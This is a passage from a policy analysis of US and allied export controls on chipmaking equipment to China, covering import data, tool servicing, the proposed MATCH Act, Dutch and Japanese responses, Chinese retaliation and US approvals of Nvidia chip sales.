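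There is less data for 2026. In March, TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) described imports as still growing, but more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) then put April's imports 7 percent below those of a year earlier and linked the decline to slower expansion of Chinese plants. One month's figure proves little, because imports can change sharply from month to month. In October 2025, Bank of America's import tracker showed imports 36 percent lower than in September but 15 percent higher than in October 2024.

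Even the annual import totals depend on which products the analyst includes. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives $47.1 billion for 2024. Measured against that figure, Silverado's 2025 total would suggest growth of almost 9 percent, twice the rate Silverado reports. The industry association SEMI puts the whole Chinese equipment market, including Chinese-made tools, at $49.3 billion in 2025 (cited in 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, 2026). Silverado's import total for that year is higher than SEMI's total for the whole market, so the customs figures must include products that SEMI leaves out.

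Customs data also doesn't reliably show which country's companies are selling. Nikkei Asia found that China's direct tool imports from the United States fell by 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Much of their equipment now comes from factories in Singapore and Malaysia, which shipped $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion of tools to China.

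### What the totals leave out

Much of the equipment behind these totals was legal for everyone to sell. Even if every country had blocked exactly the same advanced tools and allowed everything else, their combined sales to China could still have risen by 66 percent if Chinese companies were building enough plants for older chips. Some toolmakers also cited a backlog of Chinese orders that they filled when customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023.

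Sales in dollars also hide differences between machines. China bought 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36 percent of its revenue, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost much more.

The same problem affects estimates of how far China has replaced foreign tools. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports that Chinese-made tools had about 23 percent of the market by sales value but 35 percent by number installed. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts the installation share at about 25 percent a year earlier. Price probably explains part of the difference between the sales and installation shares, since a cheap cleaning machine counts as much as an immersion scanner in the installation figure. Neither percentage shows whether a plant could do without the foreign machines it still has.

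To measure alignment properly, one would need each government's licence decisions by type of machine and plant, along with records of servicing.

### How long machines run without support

The US government has objected for years to the service work that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do in advanced Chinese plants. In April 2024, Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* reported that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to end servicing of sensitive machines sold before Dutch export controls began.

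An immersion scanner needs a new excimer laser whenever the old one wears out. The lasers usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk points out that a ban on ASML's engineers might not stop those suppliers from delivering, and that if it did, Beijing RSLaser could perhaps replace them.

The shortest estimate is still one year, from ChinaTalk's experts. According to the article, Chinese plants would probably not stop running, since local engineers could stay on, including some who already work for subcontractors.

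Chinese plants already repair and upgrade some equipment without the manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a *Financial Times* report that the plants are using independent engineers and second-hand suppliers to improve the wafer stages, optics and sensors of older scanners. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that plants also take parts from one machine to repair another. In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce expects plants to stockpile spares before any ban, but doubts that outside companies could fully replace the precision components, proprietary software and process settings of the most advanced equipment.

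The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose a plant has 20 identical scanners and no new parts. It could strip five for parts to keep the other 15 running, losing a quarter of its output. The average machine might fail within a year while the plant kept running for several. But this works much less well for parts that wear out at about the same rate in every machine, such as lasers.

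A scanner can also become useless for advanced chips long before it stops working. Multiple patterning requires the machine to line up each pass very accurately with the last, so a small loss of calibration ruins 7-nanometre chips while the scanner could still make 28-nanometre ones. Estimates of when the machines will stop will therefore be later than estimates of when advanced production will suffer.

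In October 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lam and KLA had withdrawn support from YMTC. This is the closest there has been to a real test of the idea that losing American service engineers shuts a plant within a year. Four years later, YMTC is China's largest supplier of NAND, which counts against that idea. But YMTC could still turn to Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers, and ASML could still service its scanners, so the case shows little about what would happen if every supplier left, or if only ASML did.

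Losing ASML would probably be much worse. Chinese plants have few other suppliers of scanner optics or wafer stages, and CSIS expects a sudden end to ASML's deliveries or servicing would reduce output at YMTC and CXMT. It would also raise memory prices for everyone during a shortage. My guess is that advanced production would suffer within a year or two, starting with lower yields, but that some of it would survive.

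ASML already needs American permission for part of its service work. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that work with Huawei. The House committee found no approvals among the applications it reviewed. ASML could still supply these companies from the Netherlands, subject to Dutch rules.

### One supplier or several

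The YMTC case shows why the number of suppliers matters. A sole supplier can block a stage of production by refusing to sell, but when there are several, all of them have to refuse.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker needs lithography machines from a sole supplier, which refuses with a probability of 0.95. It also needs etchers from any one of four suppliers, each of which refuses with a probability of 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is:

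0.9⁴ = 0.66

An export control that depends on four fairly reliable suppliers all refusing to sell is much less reliable than one that depends on a single good supplier. To match the sole supplier's 0.95 probability of refusing, each of the four would need a probability of almost 0.99.

The chipmaker needs both kinds of machine, so either stage can block production. It succeeds only if it gets through both, and the chance of blocking it is:

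1 − (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.66) = 0.98

The second stage cuts the chipmaker's chance of success from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent. On these numbers, a coalition can still work with quite a few unreliable members, as long as the sole supplier keeps complying.

But suppliers do not decide independently, because they all face pressure from Washington and Beijing. This shared pressure can strengthen a single stage. If the four etcher companies always acted together, the chance that all of them refused would rise from 0.66 to 0.9. Shared pressure is harmful when the same event weakens both stages. Suppose the sole supplier gives way only when Washington drops its controls, and at least one etcher company always starts selling at that point too. The chance of blocking production is then 0.95, the same as with the sole supplier alone.

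Existing stocks are a bigger problem, because a refusal stops only new deliveries and China may already have more than 300 DUV machines. A chipmaker with enough scanners and spare parts can operate without the sole supplier's agreement, at least for a while. Chinese toolmakers also weaken a refusal at the etching stage, since a domestic supplier that can deliver enough machines of adequate quality will not take part. One such company reduces the 0.66 to zero, even if the other four refuse.

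Suppose there is an even chance that the chipmaker already has enough scanners, and separately an even chance that Chinese companies can supply its etchers. Each stage then blocks production only half as often as before:

1 − (1 − 0.475) × (1 − 0.33) = 0.65

The chance of blocking production has fallen from 0.98 to 0.65, even though the suppliers are as willing to refuse as they were in the first calculation.

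The assumption about etchers may even be too favorable to the coalition. Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025, particularly in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning (Tavenner, 2026, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*). In the first half of 2026, nine of China's ten listed equipment makers increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Their profit margins mostly did not improve, but Beijing may be willing to tolerate that for a long time.

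Lithography remains one of China's weakest areas. Analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese companies to produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years, but don't expect a viable Chinese alternative to EUV within a decade (The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*). If they are right, ASML's refusal to sell or service immersion scanners will constrain China much less from around 2030, while its refusal to sell EUV machines will matter for years longer.

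## The MATCH Act and other attempts to make allies' rules match

The United States has tried to bring allies' export controls closer to its own through private talks, exemptions from its rules and a supply-chain group. Under the MATCH Act, if the Netherlands or Japan did not adopt matching controls by a deadline, the United States would apply its own to their companies' sales to China.

### Talks, exemptions and Pax Silica

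The talks of late 2022 and January 2023 led to the Dutch and Japanese licence requirements, and no other method has achieved as much. However, those requirements did not cover most servicing.

The December 2024 exemption for equipment from 33 countries gives the Netherlands little incentive to refuse export licences for Chinese plants, because the country stays on the exempt list even if it grants them.

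Pax Silica is a group of countries that the US State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its members sign a political declaration that includes protecting sensitive technology but does not oblige them to refuse any export licence. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, the same month its trade minister was in Washington arguing against the MATCH Act. It could do both because membership left it in control of its own licensing decisions. For the same reason, membership is a poor guide to what a country will let its companies sell.

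### The bill's timetable

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. The original text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Later that month Baumgartner offered a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The substitute would work as follows, counting from the day it became law:

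1. By day 90, the Commerce and State departments identify the equipment and the Chinese plants that matter most. They repeat this review every year.
2. Negotiations with allies begin at once. By day 120 the departments report to Congress on progress and on any further incentives that allies might need.
3. By day 240 the departments either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or give Congress a list of those that do not.
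4. Without that certification, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to equipment from the listed countries and require licences for servicing.
5. The commerce secretary may postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The secretaries of state, defence and energy must agree, and an ally must be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to match.
6. If a country matches later, Washington may lift the controls on its exports. It must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its own, including through lenient licensing.
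7. The act expires after five years.

| | As introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licences to supply key plants | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Denial | Required, with no policy of denial |

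If the president signed the substitute on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

### Which machines and plants it covers

The bill would cover any machine or component that no "country of concern", such as China, produces in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. It would also automatically cover most of the tools already on the main US control lists. It drops the overlay limit for immersion scanners, so it would cover even the oldest models, which ASML can now sell without a Dutch licence.

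Dry DUV machines might also qualify, because Chinese lithography companies supply so few machines that it would be hard to argue that they make comparable scanners in volume. The departments would have some discretion, since the review is meant to find equipment that warrants controls on security grounds. IO+'s *ASML klem tussen VS en China door MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's revenue was at stake, roughly all it earns in China. ASML would lose less if dry machines were exempt, and either way it could keep supplying existing plants that foreign companies own and operate, such as SK Hynix's in Wuxi.

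The bill covers every plant that belongs to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, including those that make older chips, and every Chinese toolmaker. Allies would have to presume denial when their companies applied for licenses to supply these plants and toolmakers with almost anything. BIS has been more lenient, approving more than half of one American toolmaker's applications to supply SMIC, so the bill would require the United States to tighten its own licensing too.

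### Reaching a Dutch machine and a Dutch engineer

The bill would change the law only slightly for new machines. It covers any foreign product that contains controlled US content or a chip presumably made with American technology. BIS already claims authority over most advanced tools on similar grounds, so it could achieve much of the same result by removing the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan.

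Servicing is harder to control. The bill defines it broadly enough to include calibration, training, software updates and remote advice, but existing US export rules mainly govern goods, software and know-how, or what Americans do. If a Dutch engineer flies to Shanghai without parts to recalibrate a scanner that SMIC bought legally in 2021, it is not obvious that those rules cover the engineer's labour.

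The bill suggests that BIS could clarify "General Prohibition 10", which forbids anyone to service an item subject to US controls if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. But selling this scanner broke no rule. BIS would have to argue that the repair or the plant's later use of the machine was the violation, and that argument seems easier to challenge than BIS's claim over a new scanner. ASML might obey anyway, because the US government could punish it in other ways.

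The servicing clause is also oddly drafted because it is not limited to countries that fail to match US controls. If Japan adopted every control and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron's engineers could still need American licences until Washington chose to lift the requirement for Japan.

### Whether allies could match in time

The 2023 controls are a rough guide to how long matching takes. Japan took 177 days after the understanding of 27 January to bring its rule into force, and the Netherlands took 217. Both would have missed the original bill's 150-day deadline but met the substitute's 240-day deadline.

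But those counts leave out the negotiations. Japan took 289 days from the American rule of October 2022, and the Netherlands took 329. If the next round went at the same speed, Japan would need the extension and the Netherlands would be about a month late even with it. The substitute's timetable is realistic only for a government that has already decided to match.

The Netherlands and Japan already require licences for most immersion scanners. For the listed plants, they would mainly have to change their licensing policy and their rules on servicing and on goods that are currently uncontrolled. The Dutch government, which now decides case by case, would have to refuse licences almost routinely.

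An ally can also satisfy the bill with different rules that have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. This standard is sensible but hard to check, because the Dutch government does not publish its licensing decisions for each machine and plant, and the bill gives American officials no power to demand them. They could end up judging Dutch licensing from ASML's sales figures, which include many machines that no country's export controls cover.

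### Progress in Congress

The MATCH Act was not law as of 9 December 2026. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In July, Chow reported a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the bill, apparently including the MATCH Act (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

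Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 3 December that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. His endorsement is only indirect evidence of support for the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines.

IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amending and might have to wait until 2027. He still expected Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

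On 8 December, House Republicans published a new text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether this text contains either version of the MATCH Act. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report on the text by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes limits on chip exports but does not mention chipmaking equipment. That hints that the negotiators left the act out, but a short news story is weak evidence about such a long bill. The titles of the bill's nine divisions don't settle the question either, because one is "Other Matters", which could include the act.

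### The Dutch campaign

Dutch ministers have opposed the bill since at least June, when trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma discussed it in Washington with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. It was the Dutch cabinet's second such trip in a short time, and Sjoerdsma left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

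The Dutch campaign against the bill intensified in November, when the government formally rejected it, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The lower house of parliament then asked Congress directly not to pass the bill "in this form", which leaves room for a narrower bill (Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would send its own letter (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma planned more talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

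The Dutch objections are mostly about who gets to decide on export controls. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, also disputed the security argument, saying that ASML's exports would not give China a technological advantage (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act*, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own warning, in its export orders, that chips made with the controlled machines can contribute to advanced weapons. It is easier to defend for the older machines that the Netherlands still lets ASML sell.

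The Dutch have also taken the dispute to Brussels. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation instead of imposing them, IO+ reported. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, also allows it to retaliate when another country uses trade measures to force a change in a member state's policy. The MATCH Act's deadline fits that description fairly well. But retaliation would need the support of a large majority of member states, and would risk a trade dispute with the United States largely for the sake of one Dutch company.

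### Japan and the toolmakers

Japan has objected much less openly, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Tokyo Electron's losses would come mainly from servicing and from tools that are not currently controlled, such as the coaters it sells to older SMIC plants. The company has welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo, which does not mean it would accept rules set by Washington alone.

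ASML argues that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. Under the bill's test for equipment, a tool could drop out of the general category once Chinese companies made a comparable one in volume. This partly addresses ASML's objection, but it would help the company little because ASML would by then have a Chinese competitor.

American toolmakers have long complained about controls that bind them but not their foreign rivals, so they would gain from rules that applied to everyone. But the bill could also reduce their sales. It would require the Commerce Department, by day 240, to bring all American-made key equipment under countrywide controls and restrict supplies to the listed plants. Most of the American companies' Chinese revenue comes from customers that are not on any restricted list. Under a separate clause, the act does not direct officials to adopt unilateral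 controls that allies fail to match. The companies could cite this clause to seek relief if enforcement against foreign rivals failed, though it is not easy to reconcile with the duty to publish the new rules.

### Fairness against sovereignty

The House China committee's sales figures and the difference between the servicing rules are good evidence for the fairness argument. Stopping American engineers from working at an advanced plant does little to slow it down as long as Dutch and Japanese engineers keep working there.

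Supporters can also point out that Washington has already spent more than two years asking for limits on servicing, and that Chinese plants can keep buying machines and spare parts while talks continue. A deadline would at least give allies a reason not to delay.

Despite the threat of US legislation, neither the Netherlands nor Japan has adopted a servicing ban or other major equipment restriction since April. They may be waiting to see whether the bill passes, because a concession made now would be wasted if the bill failed.

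The sovereignty argument is strongest for goods with little American connection and engineers with none. It also has a practical side, because BIS depends on Dutch customs officers to inspect shipments leaving the Netherlands, and they have no duty to enforce a US licence requirement that their own government rejects. ASML would probably comply without Dutch enforcement because it is large, easy to watch and owns an American subsidiary, but a small supplier of spare parts might not.

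The effect on allies' trust is harder to measure. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their own companies in 2023 and kept control of the licences. If Washington took that control away three or four years later, an ally would have good reason to doubt any future private understanding. It might also share less information about Chinese buyers, which Washington would need to judge whether the ally's controls were working.

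The sovereignty argument doesn't address the complaint about servicing, though. The Dutch government could weaken the case for the bill by publishing how many service licences it refuses, or by using its existing rules to refuse them for the most advanced plants. It would then still be making its own decisions, as it wants to.

### Removing American parts

Critics warn that the bill would encourage foreign companies to stop buying American components, as happened with satellites. In 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellites and their parts as weapons, which in practice kept them off Chinese rockets. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of the restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. The company dropped the product line after it emerged that Aeroflex, an American supplier, had sold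 restricted components without the right licences and that some had ended up in these satellites.

ASML would find this much harder. It could perhaps buy more of its DUV lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan and fewer from its own subsidiary in San Diego, which could help keep a machine below the threshold of the ordinary de minimis rule. But the MATCH Act would treat a machine with 1 percent American content the same as one with 24 percent.

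The bill would cover even a scanner with no American parts, because the control chips inside it are made with American equipment. To avoid this, ASML would have to get those chips from a factory that uses no American equipment, which is not realistic today. The bill therefore gives companies very little legal reason to remove American parts in the next few years.

Suppliers might still redesign their machines to avoid American components, to protect themselves from a sudden cutoff. A supplier that can keep production going without parts from San Diego has less to fear from Washington, regardless of how far US jurisdiction legally extends. Over ten or twenty years, American component makers could lose business, and the dependence that makes US controls effective could weaken. The act would expire after five years, but a redesigned machine would stay in production much longer.

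### The Soviet gas pipeline

The 1982 pipeline dispute is an encouraging precedent for opponents of extraterritorial controls. After the Polish government declared martial law, the Reagan administration imposed its ban only on American companies. It then extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and licensees, including the European makers of General Electric turbines.

European governments protested the American ban and also acted against it. France ordered Dresser France, a Texas company's subsidiary, to deliver the compressors it had built. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the ban. When companies delivered, Washington cut some of them off from American oil and gas technology, but they kept delivering. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France immediately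 denied being part of any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

The episode shows that allied governments can defeat an American export ban when they act together and are willing to order their companies to ship. Nothing so far suggests that the Dutch would order ASML to ship. They want to keep the power to refuse its sales. A Dutch export licence permits a sale without requiring it, so ASML could receive one and still decide not to ship because Washington objected.

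European companies were also less dependent on the United States in 1982 than ASML is now. Some of the American turbine parts were already in Europe, and the French company Alsthom had a licence to make more. A company had to defy Washington only once to deliver a finished turbine. ASML needs new American light sources for its machines every year, and its customers outside China need American software and equipment to use alongside those machines. It would have to defy Washington repeatedly, and it has far more to lose than its sales in China.

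The political burden of Reagan's pipeline sanctions also fell on more allies. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all had contracts for the pipeline, and several countries wanted the gas. The MATCH Act would mainly affect the Netherlands and Japan, although Germany has a stake because it supplies ASML's optics. Reagan could also end his sanctions alone, whereas under the MATCH Act the administration could grant individual licences but would need Congress to repeal the underlying requirement.

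Europeans resented having to give up pipeline contracts while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. The bill's supporters should worry that the Dutch could make the same complaint. The defence bill text that RIA Novosti describes would let American companies ship certain chips to China, up to half the volume they supply to US customers, and Congress might combine this allowance with a ban on ASML's older scanners.

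A closer precedent is the dispute over ASML's older immersion scanners. The Dutch government adopted its own licence requirement for them, which replaced the American one, so Washington no longer had a say over individual sales. The MATCH Act would prevent that compromise, because a new Dutch rule would replace the American one only if the Netherlands also refused the licences that Washington would refuse.

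## Chinese retaliation and US reversals as tests of the coalition

US allies that restrict chip sales to China lose revenue and risk Chinese retaliation. The United States may also later relax the rule it asked them to match. Both have happened since 2023, but neither has led the Netherlands or Japan to repeal a chip control. The United States made the clearest retreat under Chinese pressure.

### Critical minerals

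On 3 July 2023, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. The Dutch government had published its first licence order three days earlier, and Japan's rule took effect three weeks later. China cited national security and named no country, but the timing suggests retaliation. Japan and the Netherlands were among the main buyers of Chinese gallium. China exported neither metal in August, when the requirement began, and shipments then resumed under licence. Japan and the Netherlands both brought their own rules into force on schedule and later extended them.

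In December 2024 China responded more openly to the United States, banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers the day after BIS announced its equipment and HBM controls. BIS kept those controls. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete stop to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of its output.

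Rare earths gave Beijing far more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need magnets made from them and have few other suppliers. China began to require licences to export seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs. Ford had to stop a Chicago plant for a week in May. When Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 processor to China again in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal over magnets.

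The next round began on 29 September, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. This was in effect a Chinese de minimis rule, with closer review for uses in advanced chipmaking. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce on 30 October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year.

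Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had also warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. Japan still placed controls on more equipment in May 2025, but it has never restricted servicing as the United States does. Chinese pressure may therefore have discouraged a new control, an effect that can't be seen by looking only at repealed ones.

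### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips used in almost every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the rule BIS issued on 29 September 2025 would have restricted supplies to Nexperia too. The next day, the Dutch economy minister took powers to block decisions at the company, citing serious management failings and a risk of losing its technology. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

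China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant. After China began allowing exports again, the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

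The Netherlands gave way on control of Nexperia but kept every licence requirement on ASML's machines. Beijing had not asked for a change in ASML's licences, so the Nexperia dispute is only indirect evidence of how the Dutch would respond if it did.

The dispute has also been costly for the Chinese side. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reported that Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and that its revenue fell by 94 percent. The dispute does not account for the whole fall in revenue, since Wingtech had also been selling its electronics assembly business. A Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets at Wingtech's request (Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*). Li (2026) reported in November that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech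 and three other defendants (*Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

Washington's role in this should worry other allies. Dutch court documents show that American officials said in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the coming rule. The Dutch government denies acting under American pressure. Washington suspended the rule about six weeks after issuing it, but the Netherlands is still dealing with the dispute.

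### China's measures against Japan in 2026

Relations between China and Japan worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese companies on an export control list and 20 on a watch list. On 29 June it added another 40 entities, 20 to each list, as ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026) reported.

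The control list bars Chinese and foreign exporters from supplying those Japanese entities with Chinese-made dual-use goods. Exporters selling to buyers on the watch list must apply for special licences, submit risk assessments and obtain written pledges against military use. China's commerce ministry cited Japan's "remilitarization" as the reason. The companies named in the report include divisions of Mitsubishi, Fujitsu and Komatsu, but no chip toolmaker. The cost to the named companies isn't public.

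The September measure did involve chips. It requires importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to form thin films, to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent of a shipment's value with Chinese customs. China cites dumping as the reason, and the measure is provisional until the investigation ends, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Japan leads the world in the ultrapure gas that chip plants need, so Chinese chipmakers will bear part of the cost.

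None of these Chinese measures has been proven to be retaliation for Japan's chip controls. They began only after Takaichi's remarks, whereas the most important controls dated from July 2023 and May 2025. Beijing may have chosen a chipmaking chemical to remind Tokyo of its exposure in that industry, but there is little evidence for that. Japan protested and did not relax its equipment controls. It has therefore shown that it can keep those controls during a serious quarrel with China, but it might still relax them if Beijing offered to end the quarrel in return for chipmaking machines.

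### China's response to the November 2026 rule

China's foreign ministry called the US rule on remote access "typical economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Washington has kept the rule in force, but China had taken no clear countermeasure by early December, except perhaps its draft rule on memory-bonding technology. There is therefore no damage to measure yet.

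Beijing could respond by letting part of the truce lapse. A week before the rule came out, it extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, but only for two months (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The suspension ends around 10 January 2027.

### The return of the H20 and the approval of the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales and led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. Three months later Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. In August the administration agreed to license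 the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200. The H200 scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure of total processing performance, compared with under 2,400 for the H20 and a control threshold of 4,800. BIS formally changed its licensing policy in January. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China may import no more than half the number sold in the United States, and that the US government takes up to 25 percent of the revenue.

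The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public licensing records that show requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, though it added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

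A comparison with the chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo gives a sense of the scale. If every approved chip were an H200, their combined processing performance would be:

880,000 × 15,800 = 13.9 billion

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei got 2.9 million TSMC dies. At the published speed of the original Ascend 910, they would come to:

2,900,000 × 5,120 = 14.8 billion

In six months, Washington approved almost as much computing power for China as TSMC had supplied to Huawei by mistake. TSMC could be fined $1 billion for supplying Huawei. The two cases differ legally because the buyers were different and TSMC had no licence, but an official in Taipei or The Hague could reasonably ask how dangerous these chips are.

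US approval did not guarantee that chips reached China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May, and cites an analyst who said sales stayed low because Beijing had not authorised imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. It has since stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

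### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

The September 2025 rule that Washington traded away in that year's truce would have closed an old gap in the Entity List by automatically applying the restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. Without it, a listed Chinese company can set up a subsidiary under a new name and order controlled goods through it until BIS notices and lists the subsidiary too.

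The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it until 10 January 2027, almost exactly as long as China's suspension for the 16 American entities. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the truce. Whether the rule returns in January probably depends more on trade talks than on how Chinese companies use their subsidiaries.

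A separate requirement, in force since November 2023, makes sellers obtain licences for AI chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Its status also became uncertain after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rearranged parts of it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute among officials over whether they had accidentally let Chinese subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips without licences. BIS insisted in May 2026 that the requirement had applied throughout. Such disputes matter to allies that have to match American rules, because they need to know what those rules are.

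### Asking allies to give up what American firms may sell

The United States can defend selling chips to China while banning sales of chipmaking machines, because a processor adds a fixed amount of computing power and becomes outdated within a few years, whereas a lithography scanner can print chips for decades. Lutnick argued in 2025 that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, chip sales reduce demand for Huawei's processors, and equipment controls keep Huawei from making better ones.

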